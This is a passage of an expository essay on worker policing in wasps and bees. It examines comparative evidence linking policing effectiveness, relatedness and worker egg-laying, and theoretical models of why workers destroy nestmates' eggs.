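In *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees*, Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004) considered the poor viability of worker-laid eggs. This is a less promising explanation because the parentage-based estimate of 98.4 per cent already includes eggs that failed to develop.

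### The European hornet

The hornet fits the model better. Wenseleers and Ratnieks report policing of 98.0 per cent, slightly above the critical level of 97.7 per cent, and active ovaries in 2.8 per cent of workers. The model predicts that no workers lay eggs when policing is 98.0 per cent, but that 2.8 per cent do when it is about 97.3 per cent, which is close to the reported level. Without policing, it predicts that 19 per cent of workers lay.

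The agreement between the hornet result and the model could easily be luck, because the estimate of policing effectiveness comes from a trial in which 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs survived. If a second egg had survived, the estimate would have been 96.0 per cent, and the model would have predicted that about 8 per cent of workers lay eggs. The hornet result is therefore compatible with the model but too imprecise to confirm the critical level to within a percentage point.

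### What the models hold fixed

Both papers model how workers should respond to a fixed level of policing. In nature, policing can evolve too. If it led all workers to stop laying, selection could no longer maintain the habit of eating worker-laid eggs unless that habit had some other use. Policing might then weaken until workers again benefited from laying. A balance in which a few workers lay and policing continues seems more likely than one in which no workers lay, but these models can't show where it would settle.

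Workers may also adjust their policing to the amount of laying within their lifetimes. In the Cape honeybee, a subspecies whose workers can produce daughters without mating, egg removal rises with egg laying (Pirk, Neumann and Hepburn 2002, *Egg laying and egg removal by workers are positively correlated in queenright Cape honeybee colonies*). Removing more eggs need not mean removing a larger proportion of them. Still, if half of a honeybee colony began to lay, at ten eggs each, the workers would produce over 170,000 eggs a day, and it is hard to believe that 98.4 per cent would still be removed.

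The models also leave out the possibility that workers evolve ways to evade policing. In some "anarchistic" lines of honeybees, workers lay eggs that their nestmates do not remove. With the honeybee values used above, the first worker whose eggs survived as well as the queen's would gain over 600 times what she lost by not working, so selection for such eggs should be strong.

The exact critical level depends on quantities that biologists know only roughly. But more effective policing meant fewer egg-laying workers for every colony size, relatedness and cost that Wenseleers and colleagues plotted. A comparison between species can test this prediction without a precise value of q.

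## Do fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks published the first comparative test of this question in *Nature* in 2006. Across ten species, they found that fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective. Higher relatedness went with more laying workers in colonies with a queen, and with fewer only in colonies that had lost their queen.

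### The ten species

The test needed three measurements from each species: how closely workers are related, how effective policing is, and what share of workers lay eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks had all three for only nine wasp species and the honeybee, and much of the data came from their own earlier work. All ten species live in colonies with a single queen, and the wasps all belong to one family, the Vespidae.

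The wasps were a sensible group to study. Wenseleers and colleagues had already recommended hornets and their close relatives for testing the effect of relatedness in queenless colonies, because the harm that laying does to the colony would probably also vary in a more diverse sample of species.

"Layers" in the table below are workers that meet the half-size rule for egg cells. From colonies with a queen, researchers dissected 125 to 1,150 workers of each wasp species and 10,634 honeybees. For four species, the figure for policing effectiveness is the average of an estimate from egg-survival trials and one from the parentage of males.

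| Species | Relatedness between workers | Policing effectiveness | Layers, colonies with a queen | Layers, colonies without a queen | Who polices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% | workers |
| German wasp (*Vespula germanica*) | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% | workers |
| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% | workers |
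| European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% | workers |
| Norwegian wasp (*Dolichovespula norwegica*) | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% | both |
| Median wasp (*Dolichovespula media*) | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% | queen |
| Tree wasp (*Dolichovespula sylvestris*) | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% | both |
| Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% | both |
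| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% | both |
| A paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% | both |

Some of these figures are imprecise. The 100 per cent for the German wasp comes from four trials using two colonies, in which none of 114 worker-laid eggs survived. Only 32 per cent of the queen-laid eggs survived those trials, so the true effectiveness could be as low as about 92 per cent. The trial data came from a master's thesis by K. Vuerinckx. *Worker policing in the german wasp Vespula germanica* (Bonckaert, Vuerinckx and colleagues, 2008), a journal study of policing in the species, appeared two years later. The evidence for the common wasp is stronger, because geneticists also found no workers' sons among the 171 adult males whose parentage could be determined.

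### Results with and without a queen

In colonies with a queen, a smaller share of workers laid eggs in species with more effective policing, with a correlation coefficient (R) of −0.94. R ranges from −1, when one quantity always falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, when both rise together in a straight line, and is 0 when there is no linear trend. If policing effectiveness and the share of workers laying eggs were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise by chance in about one in 25,000 samples of ten species.

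The correlation between relatedness and the share of workers that lay eggs was positive (R = +0.82). If restraint were mainly voluntary, it should have been negative, with the fewest layers among the closest relatives. Relatedness and the share of layers were both lowest in the honeybee and both highest in *P. chinensis*. Wenseleers and Ratnieks explained the positive correlation by policing, which in their data was more effective where relatedness was lower (R = −0.60).

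Queenless colonies allow a better test of voluntary altruism because policing stops when the queen is gone. In these colonies, a smaller share of workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher (R = −0.79), as Hamilton's rule predicts. Ratnieks and Wenseleers regard this as strong support for the rule.

Theory predicts the order of the species better than it predicts the percentage of workers that lay eggs. For queenless colonies, the simplest model (1 − r) predicts 54 per cent for the German wasp and 29 per cent for the Norwegian wasp, but the observed figures are 32 and 8 per cent. In nine of the ten species, the observed percentage is between about a quarter and three-fifths of the predicted one.

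A higher cost of laying could explain the shortfall. With c again setting how sharply laying lowers the colony's output, the predicted share in a queenless colony is

z = (1 − r)/(1 − r + cr)

Values of c between about 2 and 5 would make the model fit the nine species, and they are far more plausible than the 1,700 or so that the honeybee would need in a colony with a queen but no policing. Laying does seem to reduce a colony's productivity. Wenseleers and colleagues cite queenless colonies of three wasp species that produced 50, 75 and 74 per cent as much as equally large colonies with a queen. The 75 per cent figure is for *P. chinensis*, the only one of the ten species whose share of layers matches the simplest model (26 per cent observed, 25 per cent predicted). With c at 1, a colony in which a quarter of the workers lay should produce three-quarters of the maximum, so both figures for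 *P. chinensis* agree with the model.

### Correcting for shared ancestry

Related species may resemble each other because they inherited the same traits. If the ancestor of the common wasp and the German wasp already had strict policing and few egg-laying workers, the two species provide only one piece of evidence.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks accounted for the species' shared ancestry using phylogenetically independent contrasts, which replace the species' values with differences between branches of the family tree. The method subtracts one species' values from those of its closest relative and uses a weighted average of the pair to estimate their ancestor's values. It then compares that ancestor with its own nearest relative, and so on to the root of the tree. Ten species give nine differences, each reflecting separate evolutionary change.

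For example, policing in the common and German wasps is on average 100 per cent effective, and an average of 1.3 per cent of their workers lay eggs. In the red wasp, a relative, policing is 72.3 per cent effective and 9.2 per cent of workers lay eggs. Across this split in the evolutionary tree, the common and German wasps are therefore about 28 percentage points higher in policing effectiveness and about 8 points lower in the share of workers that lay eggs.

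After the correction, more effective policing was still associated with fewer egg-laying workers (p = 0.000006). Higher relatedness was still associated with more egg-laying workers in colonies with a queen (p = 0.04) and fewer in colonies without one (p = 0.03). Wenseleers and Ratnieks assumed that all branches of the tree were equally long, but they report that other assumptions led to the same conclusions.

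The method corrects for ancestry, but one unusual species can still strongly influence the result. The estimate for the common ancestor of the nine wasps depends on two values, that of *P. chinensis* and a combined value for the other eight. When all branches are given equal length, *P. chinensis* contributes more than half of the estimate. It therefore strongly affects the two largest differences in the analysis, the one between *P. chinensis* and the other wasps and the one between all the wasps and the honeybee. The very small p-value for policing depends heavily on this one species.

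### Removing the two extreme species

A rank correlation uses only the order of the species, which limits the influence of extreme values. The table below gives the rank correlations for all ten species and for the eight other than the honeybee and *P. chinensis*.

| Comparison | All ten species | Without the honeybee and *P. chinensis* |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and policing, with a queen | −0.91 | −0.90 |
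| Layers and relatedness, with a queen | +0.67 | +0.35 |
| Layers and relatedness, without a queen | −0.72 | −0.95 |

The policing result barely changes in the smaller group, although the ordinary correlation, calculated on the untransformed percentages, weakens from −0.94 to −0.70. The red wasp causes this drop because its policing is much weaker than that of the other seven species, yet only 9 per cent of its workers lay eggs. It still ranks towards the end with weak policing and many laying workers, as the theory predicts.

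The evidence for a positive link between relatedness and egg-laying workers is much weaker. With eight species, chance would often produce a rank correlation of +0.35. Even with all ten, the size of the correlation depends on the scale used. The published +0.82 uses the logarithm of the percentage of workers that lay, which emphasises the honeybee's very low figure. The untransformed percentages give only +0.59. The data therefore show that higher relatedness does not go with fewer egg-laying workers in colonies with a queen, but they are weak evidence that it goes with more.

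The result for queenless colonies becomes stronger without the two extremes, but it then depends mostly on a difference between two groups. The three *Vespula* species have low relatedness and 20 to 32 per cent of their workers lay eggs, while the five hornets and *Dolichovespula* wasps have higher relatedness and 8 to 14 per cent do. Much of that pattern could result from a single split between their ancestors.

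### Separating policing from relatedness

Policing is more effective where relatedness is lower, so the correlation of either one with the number of laying workers may partly reflect the effect of the other. A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are linked after removing what each shares with a third. Across all ten species, the partial rank correlation between policing effectiveness and laying workers is −0.86 when relatedness is held constant. The correlation between relatedness and laying workers falls to +0.38 when policing is held constant.

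That second number fits poorly with both the theory and the idea that restraint is voluntary. Both predict that closer relatives should lay less at a given level of policing, so the number should be negative. The honeybee and the hornet have nearly the same measured policing, but the hornet's workers are more than twice as closely related and 40 times as likely to have active ovaries. With only ten species, however, the true partial correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.8. The expected effect of relatedness may exist but be too small to detect beside the effect of policing.

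The evidence that relatedness affects policing is also weaker than the evidence that policing affects laying. Wenseleers and Ratnieks reported a correlation of −0.60 between relatedness and policing, with a p-value of 0.03 from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. In the same study, the difference in body size between queens and workers also had a correlation of −0.60 with the share of workers that lay eggs in colonies with a queen. They used a two-tailed test for that correlation, got a p-value of 0.07 and treated it as no effect. A one-tailed test is reasonable when theory has already predicted the direction, but the two correlations are equally strong.

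Body size is unlikely to explain even part of the pattern in the table. Workers that are much smaller than their queen might lay less because they are less able to reproduce, not because they are restrained, but in queenless colonies size difference has almost no correlation with laying (−0.09). Honeybee workers, which almost never lay beside a queen, are also the most likely of all ten species to have active ovaries without one.

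### Does policing cause the restraint?

A correlation across species cannot show which trait came first. Effective policing may favour workers that refrain from laying eggs, as the models predict. But this restraint may also make policing look more effective, because when there are few eggs to find, workers can destroy nearly all of them. Both could be true, and each would then reinforce the other.

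A third trait could also produce the pattern, because the four species with the fewest layers may share something besides effective policing. Workers do all the policing in these species, which have at most 2.8 per cent layers, while the queen does some or all of it in the other six, which have at least 5.7 per cent. Large colonies are an obvious candidate, since honeybee colonies have about 30,000 workers and common wasp colonies about 2,500, though hornet colonies have only about 400. In the model, however, a larger colony should have more layers at a given level of policing, so size alone would not explain why these species have so few. Policing and layers are also negatively correlated within the other six species (rank correlation −0.77), although six is a very small sample.

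Comparing colonies of the same species with and without a queen avoids many of these problems, because the workers have the same ancestry and anatomy. When a colony loses its queen, the share of workers that lay eggs rises about 500-fold in the honeybee, 29-fold in the common wasp, 20-fold in the German wasp and fourfold in the hornet. In the other six species, it at most roughly doubles.

The model predicts some increase even without policing, because a queenless colony has no young queens to lose when workers stop working. Its formula for a large colony with a queen and no policing can be written as

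(1 − r)/(1 − r + 2cr)

The queenless formula differs only in having cr in place of 2cr, so the share of workers that lay without a queen is always less than twice the share with one, whatever the relatedness or the cost of laying. The smaller increases can therefore be explained without policing. The increases in the honeybee, the two *Vespula* wasps and the hornet are too large to explain this way, and these are the four species whose policing is at least 98 per cent effective. I think this is better evidence for enforcement than the correlation of −0.94, because it compares colonies of the same species with and without a queen.

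Losing the queen changes more than policing. The colony also loses her chemical signals and will soon die out, so its workers give up little future work by laying eggs. Workers also don't need to notice that policing has stopped. Selection may have favoured workers that develop their ovaries when the queen disappears, because in past generations eggs laid at that point usually survived.

### Three species that fit badly

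In the Norwegian wasp, the Saxon wasp and *P. chinensis*, the share of workers that lay eggs does not increase when the colony loses its queen. All three species appear to have some policing, so this share should rise when policing stops.

The samples for the first two species were small. Researchers found active ovaries in 16 of 201 Norwegian wasp workers with a queen and 15 of 190 without one. For the Saxon wasp, the counts were 19 of 160 with a queen and 18 of 149 without. Sampling error could hide an increase of about five percentage points in the Norwegian wasp and seven in the Saxon wasp, and more if workers from the same colony tend to be alike. But the model predicts that in queenless colonies 29 per cent of Norwegian wasp workers and 38 per cent of Saxon wasp workers should lay, and such large increases would have been obvious.

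The Saxon wasp figures may also mix colonies at different stages. Foster and Ratnieks had earlier concluded that Saxon wasp workers police only when their queen has mated with several males. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, rejected that explanation in favour of the colony's age, noting that the earlier conclusion came from a relatively small sample. Workers reproduce more as the colony develops. If researchers dissected workers late in the season, many may already have been laying beside the queen, and her loss would then have made less difference. The single figure of 87.5 per cent for policing would also not show changes over the season.

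In the *P. chinensis* row, the percentages of workers that lay eggs (32 with a queen and 26 without one) come from separate studies by different research groups. In their 2004 paper, Wenseleers and colleagues gave the figures as 14 and 25 per cent, both from a 1998 study by T. Suzuki. On those numbers, losing the queen does increase laying, by the amount expected if there were little or no policing. The apparent fall in the later table may therefore result from comparing two different samples.

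Using 14 per cent instead of 32 weakens the main result but does not reverse it. The ordinary correlation between the effectiveness of policing and the percentage of workers that lay eggs changes from −0.94 to −0.76. The rank correlation stays the same because *P. chinensis* has the highest percentage with either figure.

### Later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the test with more species. The larger surveys of male parentage do not measure how many workers try to lay. Recent comparative work has much larger datasets but does not test policing effectiveness. Turner's recent Oxford thesis, *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects*, uses 546 ant species to study the size difference between queens and workers and workers' loss of the ability to reproduce. It also uses 582 species of ants, bees and wasps to examine whether the way groups form affects cooperation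 and sterility.

Egg-laying by workers has also been measured in other insects. Heikki Helanterä and Lotta Sundström examined workers' ovaries and egg-laying in nine species of *Formica* ants. In three of these species, about one in five workers was fully equipped to lay, and in one of the three, *F. truncorum*, workers laid as many as a quarter of the eggs (*Wood ant queen has no egg-laying monopoly*, 2007). To include such ants in the comparison, researchers would also need to measure how well worker-laid and queen-laid eggs survive in each species. That takes more effort than dissection, but a few distantly related ants and bees, some with weak policing and some with strict policing, would add more to the test than the same number of extra wasps.

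## Is policing an alternative to kin selection or a product of it?

In Hamilton's rule, policing reduces the benefit of laying eggs and leaves the cost unchanged. This explains why some workers refrain from laying, but not why others search the comb for workers' eggs. The first evolutionary explanation biologists proposed for that behavior was relatedness. Enforcement and relatedness are therefore only partly competing explanations, because relatedness may be why workers police.

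### The two-mating threshold

Suppose a worker eats an egg laid by another worker, and the colony rears one of the queen's sons in its place. Her gain is her relatedness to the brother minus her average relatedness to the nephew, which depends on k, the effective number of fathers:

0.25 − (0.125 + 0.25/k) = 0.125 − 0.25/k

which is positive only when k is above 2.

| Effective matings (k) | Worker's relatedness to a queen's son | Worker's relatedness to another worker's son | Worker's gain from the exchange | Queen's gain from the exchange |
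|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.10 | +0.25 |

The sign changes because nephews, unlike brothers, can carry genes from the workers' fathers, and with ten fathers most of those genes come from males unrelated to the policing worker. The reproductive value of males does not affect the threshold, since the egg she eats and the egg that replaces it are both male.

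The queen always gains by replacing a grandson with a son, because she is related to her sons by 0.5 and to her daughters' sons by 0.25, however many males she mated with. In a colony with one father, her interests therefore conflict with her workers' over which males to rear. Wenseleers and colleagues add that queen policing must impose little burden, and note that the species known to have it live in small colonies, where one queen has a better chance of controlling her workers' egg laying.

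Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, trace the argument to Christopher Starr, who made it without a mathematical model in 1984. Starr counted matings by how paternity was divided among the males, so a queen whose three mates father 80, 10 and 10 per cent of her workers has only about 1.5 effective matings. In 1987 Woyciechowski and Łomnicki reached the same threshold by calculating how genes for policing would spread, and found that selection was neutral when queens mated twice. Ratnieks confirmed this in 1988 with a similar genetic model, a year before he and Visscher published the egg-transfer experiment.

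The threshold of two matings is based on the assumption that each worker's son displaces exactly one queen's son. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, lets this rate vary. If each worker's son displaces only 0.9 of a queen's son, because the colony rears some workers' sons as extras, his condition puts the threshold at 2.5 matings. If each displaces half a queen's son or less, workers do not gain from policing at any number of matings. The threshold is also based on the assumption that workers treat all nephews alike. A worker who could tell her full sisters' eggs from her half-sisters' eggs would do best to spare her full sisters' (relatedness 0.375) and eat her half-sisters' (0.125).

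### When policing changes the colony's output

In Ratnieks's 1988 model, policing could also raise or lower the number of offspring that the colony rears. A large enough rise makes policing spread even when queens mate once, while a drop could stop it from spreading when they mate three times. Ratnieks expected a rise, because workers could check for worker-laid eggs while cleaning cells and warming the brood, and could recover some of the nutrients by eating the eggs.

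Hamilton's rule gives the increase in colony output needed for selection to favour policing. Take a colony that rears equal numbers of males and females, nearly all of them the queen's. If the workers share one father, a worker's relatedness to a brother and a sister adds up to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. She loses 0.125 in relatedness for each worker's son that policing replaces with a queen's son, so if policing replaces 1 per cent of the males, output must rise by at least 0.125 per cent. With two fathers, any rise is enough. With ten, her relatedness to a brother and a sister adds up to 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, and she gains 0.10 for each male replaced. Selection then favours policing even if output falls, as long as the fall is less than 0.18 per cent for every 1 per cent of males replaced.

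Acquiescence is a poor explanation of how egg-eating first spread, even though workers that give up laying go back to work and so could raise colony output. Olejarz and colleagues point out that policing reduces laying in the short term only if workers respond to it within their lifetimes, and they consider such a response unlikely. If restraint instead evolves over many generations, colonies without the gene for policing share in the benefit. Attacks on laying workers, by contrast, can send the victims back to work at once. Policing may also lower output, because police spend time on it and sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake.

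### How robust is the relatedness argument?

The 2016 model follows a gene that makes workers police. While the gene is rare, it occurs in two kinds of colony. In one, the queen carries one copy and half of her workers police. In the other, one of her n mates carries it and 1/n of the workers police. Whether the gene spreads depends on how many of the males in each kind of colony are the queen's sons and on how much each colony produces. If policing does not affect output, the gene fails to spread when queens mate once, is neutral when they mate twice and spreads when they mate three times, which confirms the old result.

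Olejarz and colleagues argue that small changes in colony output can overturn this result. In one of their examples, queens mate once and produce 99 per cent of males when half the workers police, and all males when every worker does. Output rises in proportion to the number of workers that police. The gene for policing spreads if full policing raises output by 0.26 per cent, but disappears if the increase is 0.24 per cent. In a similar example where queens mate three times, a loss of about 0.2 per cent is enough to stop policing from spreading. The usual argument assumes that policing has no effect on output, which they regard as unrealistic because it must have some effect.

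The changes in output are small because of the numbers chosen for the example. When half of the workers can do nearly all the policing, adding the other half hardly affects whose sons the colony rears, so relatedness has little influence. If the queen's share with half of the workers policing is 75 per cent instead of 99, output must rise by about 7 per cent under the same equation. Small changes in output therefore matter most where a few police are enough. A few may often be enough, but nobody has measured how often.

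For genes that change the amount of policing only slightly, the model gives a simple condition. Let M be the queen's share of the males. Policing increases if the proportional change in output, divided by the change in M, is greater than

(2 − k)/(2(2 + k + kM))

When M is close to 1, this is 0.125 for one mating, 0 for two and −0.18 for ten, the same figures that Hamilton's rule gave above. The two methods also agree at lower values of M, once the calculation includes the higher reproductive value of males whose mothers are workers. With ten matings, policing could spread at every small step as the queen's share rose from zero to 100 per cent, even if the steps together reduced the colony's output by about a fifth. The relatedness argument therefore holds in the honeybee even if policing causes more than a tiny loss of efficiency.

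The agreement bears on Olejarz and colleagues' larger claim that policing lends no support to inclusive fitness theory. They give two reasons. First, Woyciechowski and Łomnicki, like Ratnieks, used standard population genetics and never calculated inclusive fitness. Second, they say, inclusive fitness theory assumes that each individual makes a separate contribution to the reproduction of every other, whereas the effects of many policing workers do not simply add up. The first reason is weak, because a result can support a theory however it was first derived. The exact genetic models that Wenseleers and colleagues built for egg laying by workers gave the same numbers as inclusive fitness in every case.

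The second reason matters more when a gene has a large effect. The condition for policing to spread when rare then differs from the condition for it to persist once common, so a single inequality cannot describe every possible outcome. When queens mate twice, policing spreads if colonies in which half of the workers police produce more than colonies with no police. It persists if colonies in which all workers police produce more than colonies in which three-quarters do. If output peaks when about half of the workers police, the first condition holds and the second fails, so police and non-police coexist indefinitely. If output is lowest at an intermediate number of police, policing may be unable to spread when rare but able to persist once common. With some relationships of this kind between output and the number of police, policing could even spread under single mating and not under double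 mating.

These reversals occur only if colony output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as the number of police increases. Olejarz and colleagues agree that multiple mating favours policing when output only rises or only falls. They also note that there are few reliable measurements of how policing affects output, so it's not clear how often the reversals matter in real colonies.

Their complaint about the evidence is fair. Biologists have treated policing as support for the relatedness argument in species whose queens mate several times, but have attributed it to other benefits in species whose queens mate once. A theory that allows for both relatedness and output can fit nearly any species unless someone measures the output. The common wasp has almost complete policing with 1.9 effective matings, which already suggests that relatedness is not always the whole reason.

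### Why low relatedness can mean less laying

Bourke expected low relatedness to lead to more laying by workers, while Ratnieks expected it to lead to less. Both predictions are correct because they concern different decisions. As relatedness falls, a worker has less reason to refrain from laying and more reason to eat the eggs of others. If policing becomes effective enough, fewer workers lay despite their stronger incentive to do so.

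If relatedness were the only reason to police, laying workers should be most common where queens mate about twice. At that point, the model without policing predicts that a third of workers should lay, and eating a nestmate's egg brings no gain in relatedness. Queen policing and gains in colony output will blur this pattern, but a straight-line correlation between relatedness and laying is a poor test of either idea because laying should peak at intermediate relatedness.

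### Policing that protects the group

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank modelled a more general kind of policing, in which competition damages the whole group and anyone who represses it pays a cost. He introduced the idea in a 1995 paper, *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, and set out the model again in his 2003 review. An individual's competitiveness is z and its investment in policing is a, and the group averages are Z and A. If competing has no direct cost, the individual's fitness is

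(1 − ca) × [A + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

where c now stands for the cost of policing. The first term is the individual's vigour after paying that cost. The second is its share of the group's resources, of which a fraction A is divided equally and the rest goes to individuals in proportion to their competitiveness. The third is the success of the group, which falls as unrepressed competition rises.

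Without policing, competitiveness settles at 1 − r, where r is an individual's relatedness to its group, itself included. The group's success is then r. A little policing raises that success in proportion to (1 − r)/r. Weighting this by r, the individual's relatedness to the group that benefits, gives a return of 1 − r. Policing therefore spreads when

r < 1 − c

If c is 0.5, policing spreads at the honeybee's relatedness of 0.3 but not among full sisters at 0.75. Frank (1996) called it surprising that low relatedness should favour policing. Policing brings little benefit among close relatives because they already restrain themselves.

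Low relatedness favours policing in both Starr's argument and Frank's, but for different reasons. In Starr's, it makes workers less related to their nephews than to their brothers, so selection can favour eating other workers' eggs even if the colony produces nothing extra. In Frank's, it leaves more damaging competition for policing to repress. Frank's model also applies to unrelated individuals. In a group of ten strangers, r is 0.1 because each individual is a tenth of its own group, so policing can spread because it directly benefits the individual that does it.

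Frank's condition may overstate how easily policing evolves. At a relatedness of 0.3, his unpoliced group loses 70 per cent of its potential success, so policing could recover a great deal even if it uses many resources. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) report in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that an earlier critic objected that the model's assumptions made policing especially likely to evolve.

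### Enforcement without kinship

Ågren and colleagues define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least in part, because it reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance, and they find examples at every level of life. In less than 40 years, fruit flies in America evolved a way to silence the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome and can make flies sterile. Mammals destroy cells that begin to divide out of control. Some fig trees drop fruits whose wasps failed to pollinate them, and in the fig species that do this most reliably, more of the wasps carry pollen. This comparison across species closely resembles the one between policing and egg-laying by workers in wasps and bees.

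Fig trees and wasps are different species, so shared genes cannot explain why the trees punish wasps. A tree benefits directly, because it avoids feeding the larvae of wasps that did not pollinate it. Ågren and colleagues modeled six systems, ranging from early replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved over a wide range of conditions in each model, though it could fail to evolve if it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. Enforcement therefore doesn't need kin selection, and it explains cooperation in many cases where kin selection cannot.

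How far this generalises depends partly on the definition of enforcement, which includes choosing a better partner as well as punishing a bad one. Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted that enforcement is central to cooperation but thought the term too broad, and Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected that objection in a published reply. The disagreement matters little for insect societies, because eating a nestmate's eggs is enforcement even on a narrow definition. Who benefits does matter, and most policing workers gain through the relatives that the colony rears. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note, however, that in some species policing workers also lay eggs themselves and so gain directly by removing a rival's.

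### What "more than relatedness" can mean

According to Ågren and colleagues, kin selection and enforcement are not independent explanations where enforcement itself evolves because it helps relatives. They can still be rivals in another sense, because the usual account of altruism by kin selection leaves enforcement out, and experiments can test that account against one that includes it. The comparison of ten species provides such a test, and it found that workers' egg laying was more closely associated with policing than with relatedness.

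Enforcement can be the immediate reason that few workers lay eggs, while inclusive fitness remains the underlying explanation. In the model of acquiescence, with a colony the size of a honeybee's and a queen as fertile as Wenseleers and colleagues assumed, no workers should lay if policing is 99.9 per cent effective, whether their relatedness to each other is 0.3 or 0.75. Without policing, 54 per cent should lay at a relatedness of 0.3 and 14 per cent at 0.75. Strict policing thus removes most of the direct effect of relatedness on laying, even if relatedness produced the policing.

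Policing can deter a worker from laying only because the colony raises fewer of her siblings when she lays, a loss that Wenseleers and colleagues weigh against her few surviving sons. Workers held back by policing still pass on genes through the siblings they rear, which is why the University of Sussex, in its account of this research, says that they are not working as slaves. If the brood were unrelated to her, losing some of it would not reduce her inclusive fitness. Any chance of rearing a son would then make laying worthwhile, and only perfect policing could remove that advantage.

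## Do workers destroy eggs to favour closer relatives or to keep the colony productive?

A worker that eats a nestmate's egg could benefit in several ways. Under the relatedness hypothesis, she makes room for a closer relative. Under what Hammond and Keller call the efficiency hypothesis, she keeps the colony productive, because unchecked egg-laying lowers its output. Biologists have also suggested that she makes the brood more female, removes eggs that would never hatch, or frees cells for her own eggs. One eaten egg could bring several of these benefits, but each explanation predicts a different pattern.

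| Proposed benefit | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer relatives | Workers police where queens have more than two effective mates | Workers police under single mating |
| Higher output | Workers police where laying harms the colony most, whatever the number of mates | Output is no higher with policing than without it |
| More females | Workers police where they are much closer to sisters than to brothers | Eaten eggs do not make way for females |
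| Fewer dead eggs | Workers eat dead eggs, whoever laid them | Workers eat live worker-laid eggs and leave dead queen-laid ones |
| Room for own eggs | Police workers lay, and some of their sons survive | Workers without developed ovaries do the policing |

The benefit of rearing more females depends on a conflict between workers and the queen over the sex of the brood. In a colony with one father, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to a sister and 0.25 to a brother, so workers favour more females than the queen does. If a worker eats another worker's egg and the queen lays a female egg in the cell, the colony rears a sister (0.75) instead of a nephew (0.375). Killing a male at this stage wastes little, because no one has fed him yet. The gain lasts only while colonies in general rear fewer females than workers favour, because a female's reproductive value falls as females become more common.

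Higher colony output helps a police worker only because the extra brood are her relatives, so evidence for the efficiency hypothesis is not evidence against kin selection.

### What unchecked laying costs a colony

Workers that lay eggs do less work. Wenseleers and colleagues cite a study of the ant *Leptothorax allardycei* in which contests for dominance among workers in queenless colonies cut the time spent on brood care by 15 per cent. In *Polistes fuscatus*, the output of queenless colonies was 50 per cent of that of colonies with a queen. The figure was 75 per cent in *P. chinensis* and 74 per cent in the prairie yellowjacket, *Vespula atropilosa*. Observers of queenless yellowjacket nests never saw laying workers forage or build the nest's outer covering, and rarely saw them feed larvae. When active, these workers laid eggs or harassed others.

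Queenless colonies are an imperfect guide to what would happen in a colony with a queen and no policing. A queenless colony has lost its source of new workers as well as its policing, and it will soon die out. Upkeep also suffers. Helanterä, Tofilski and colleagues (2006), in *Worker policing in the common wasp Vespula vulgaris*, found fungus on nine of ten combs from queenless colonies but on only three of ten from colonies with a queen. Some of the lost output may therefore be due to the queen's absence rather than to workers laying eggs. A large share of the workers in a queenless colony may also lay, so its output is weak evidence of how much harm the first few laying workers would do in a colony with a queen.

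These figures also measure how much productivity a colony loses when workers lay eggs, not how much it gains when workers eat them, since a worker that loses an egg can lay another. To test the efficiency hypothesis directly, researchers would have to stop workers from policing in some colonies with a queen and compare their output with that of normal colonies.

The loss caused by policing is better known, at least in the honeybee. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* tracked eggs left where the queen had laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs from drone cells and 4.1 per cent from worker cells. The queen soon refilled most of these cells, leaving only about 1.5 per cent of each kind without a replacement egg. A small rise in colony output would offset this loss, and when the workers have ten fathers, selection can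 favour policing without any rise.

### The dispute over the Saxon wasp

Some Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) queens mate once and others mate two or three times, so researchers can compare colonies that differ in relatedness but otherwise live in the same way. If workers can tell how many fathers their colony has, the relatedness hypothesis predicts that they will police only in colonies with several fathers.

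Foster and Ratnieks reported this pattern in Britain in 2000. According to *A test of worker policing theory in an advanced eusocial wasp* (Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues, 2005), workers' sons made up 48 per cent of males in six colonies whose queens had mated once, but 4 per cent in three whose queens had mated more often. However, those three had an average of only 1.99 effective fathers, and with two, workers gain nothing in relatedness by replacing a nephew with a brother. Relatedness could explain why workers in the six colonies tolerated other workers' eggs, but there would have to be some other benefit to explain why workers in the other three ate them, though a small one would be enough.

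Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the test with 11 Danish colonies with a queen. They also estimated each colony's stage of development by dividing its comb area by the area expected in a finished nest. The stage of development predicted the share of workers' sons but the number of fathers did not, a difference that is clear in five of the colonies.

| Effective fathers | Nest completed | Males that were workers' sons |
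|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 51% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 64% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 89% | 50% |
| 2.75 | 63% | 4% |
| 2.95 | 100% | 64% |

The relatedness hypothesis predicts that the last of these colonies should have the fewest workers' sons, but it had the most of the 11. A curve based on nest completion alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between colonies.

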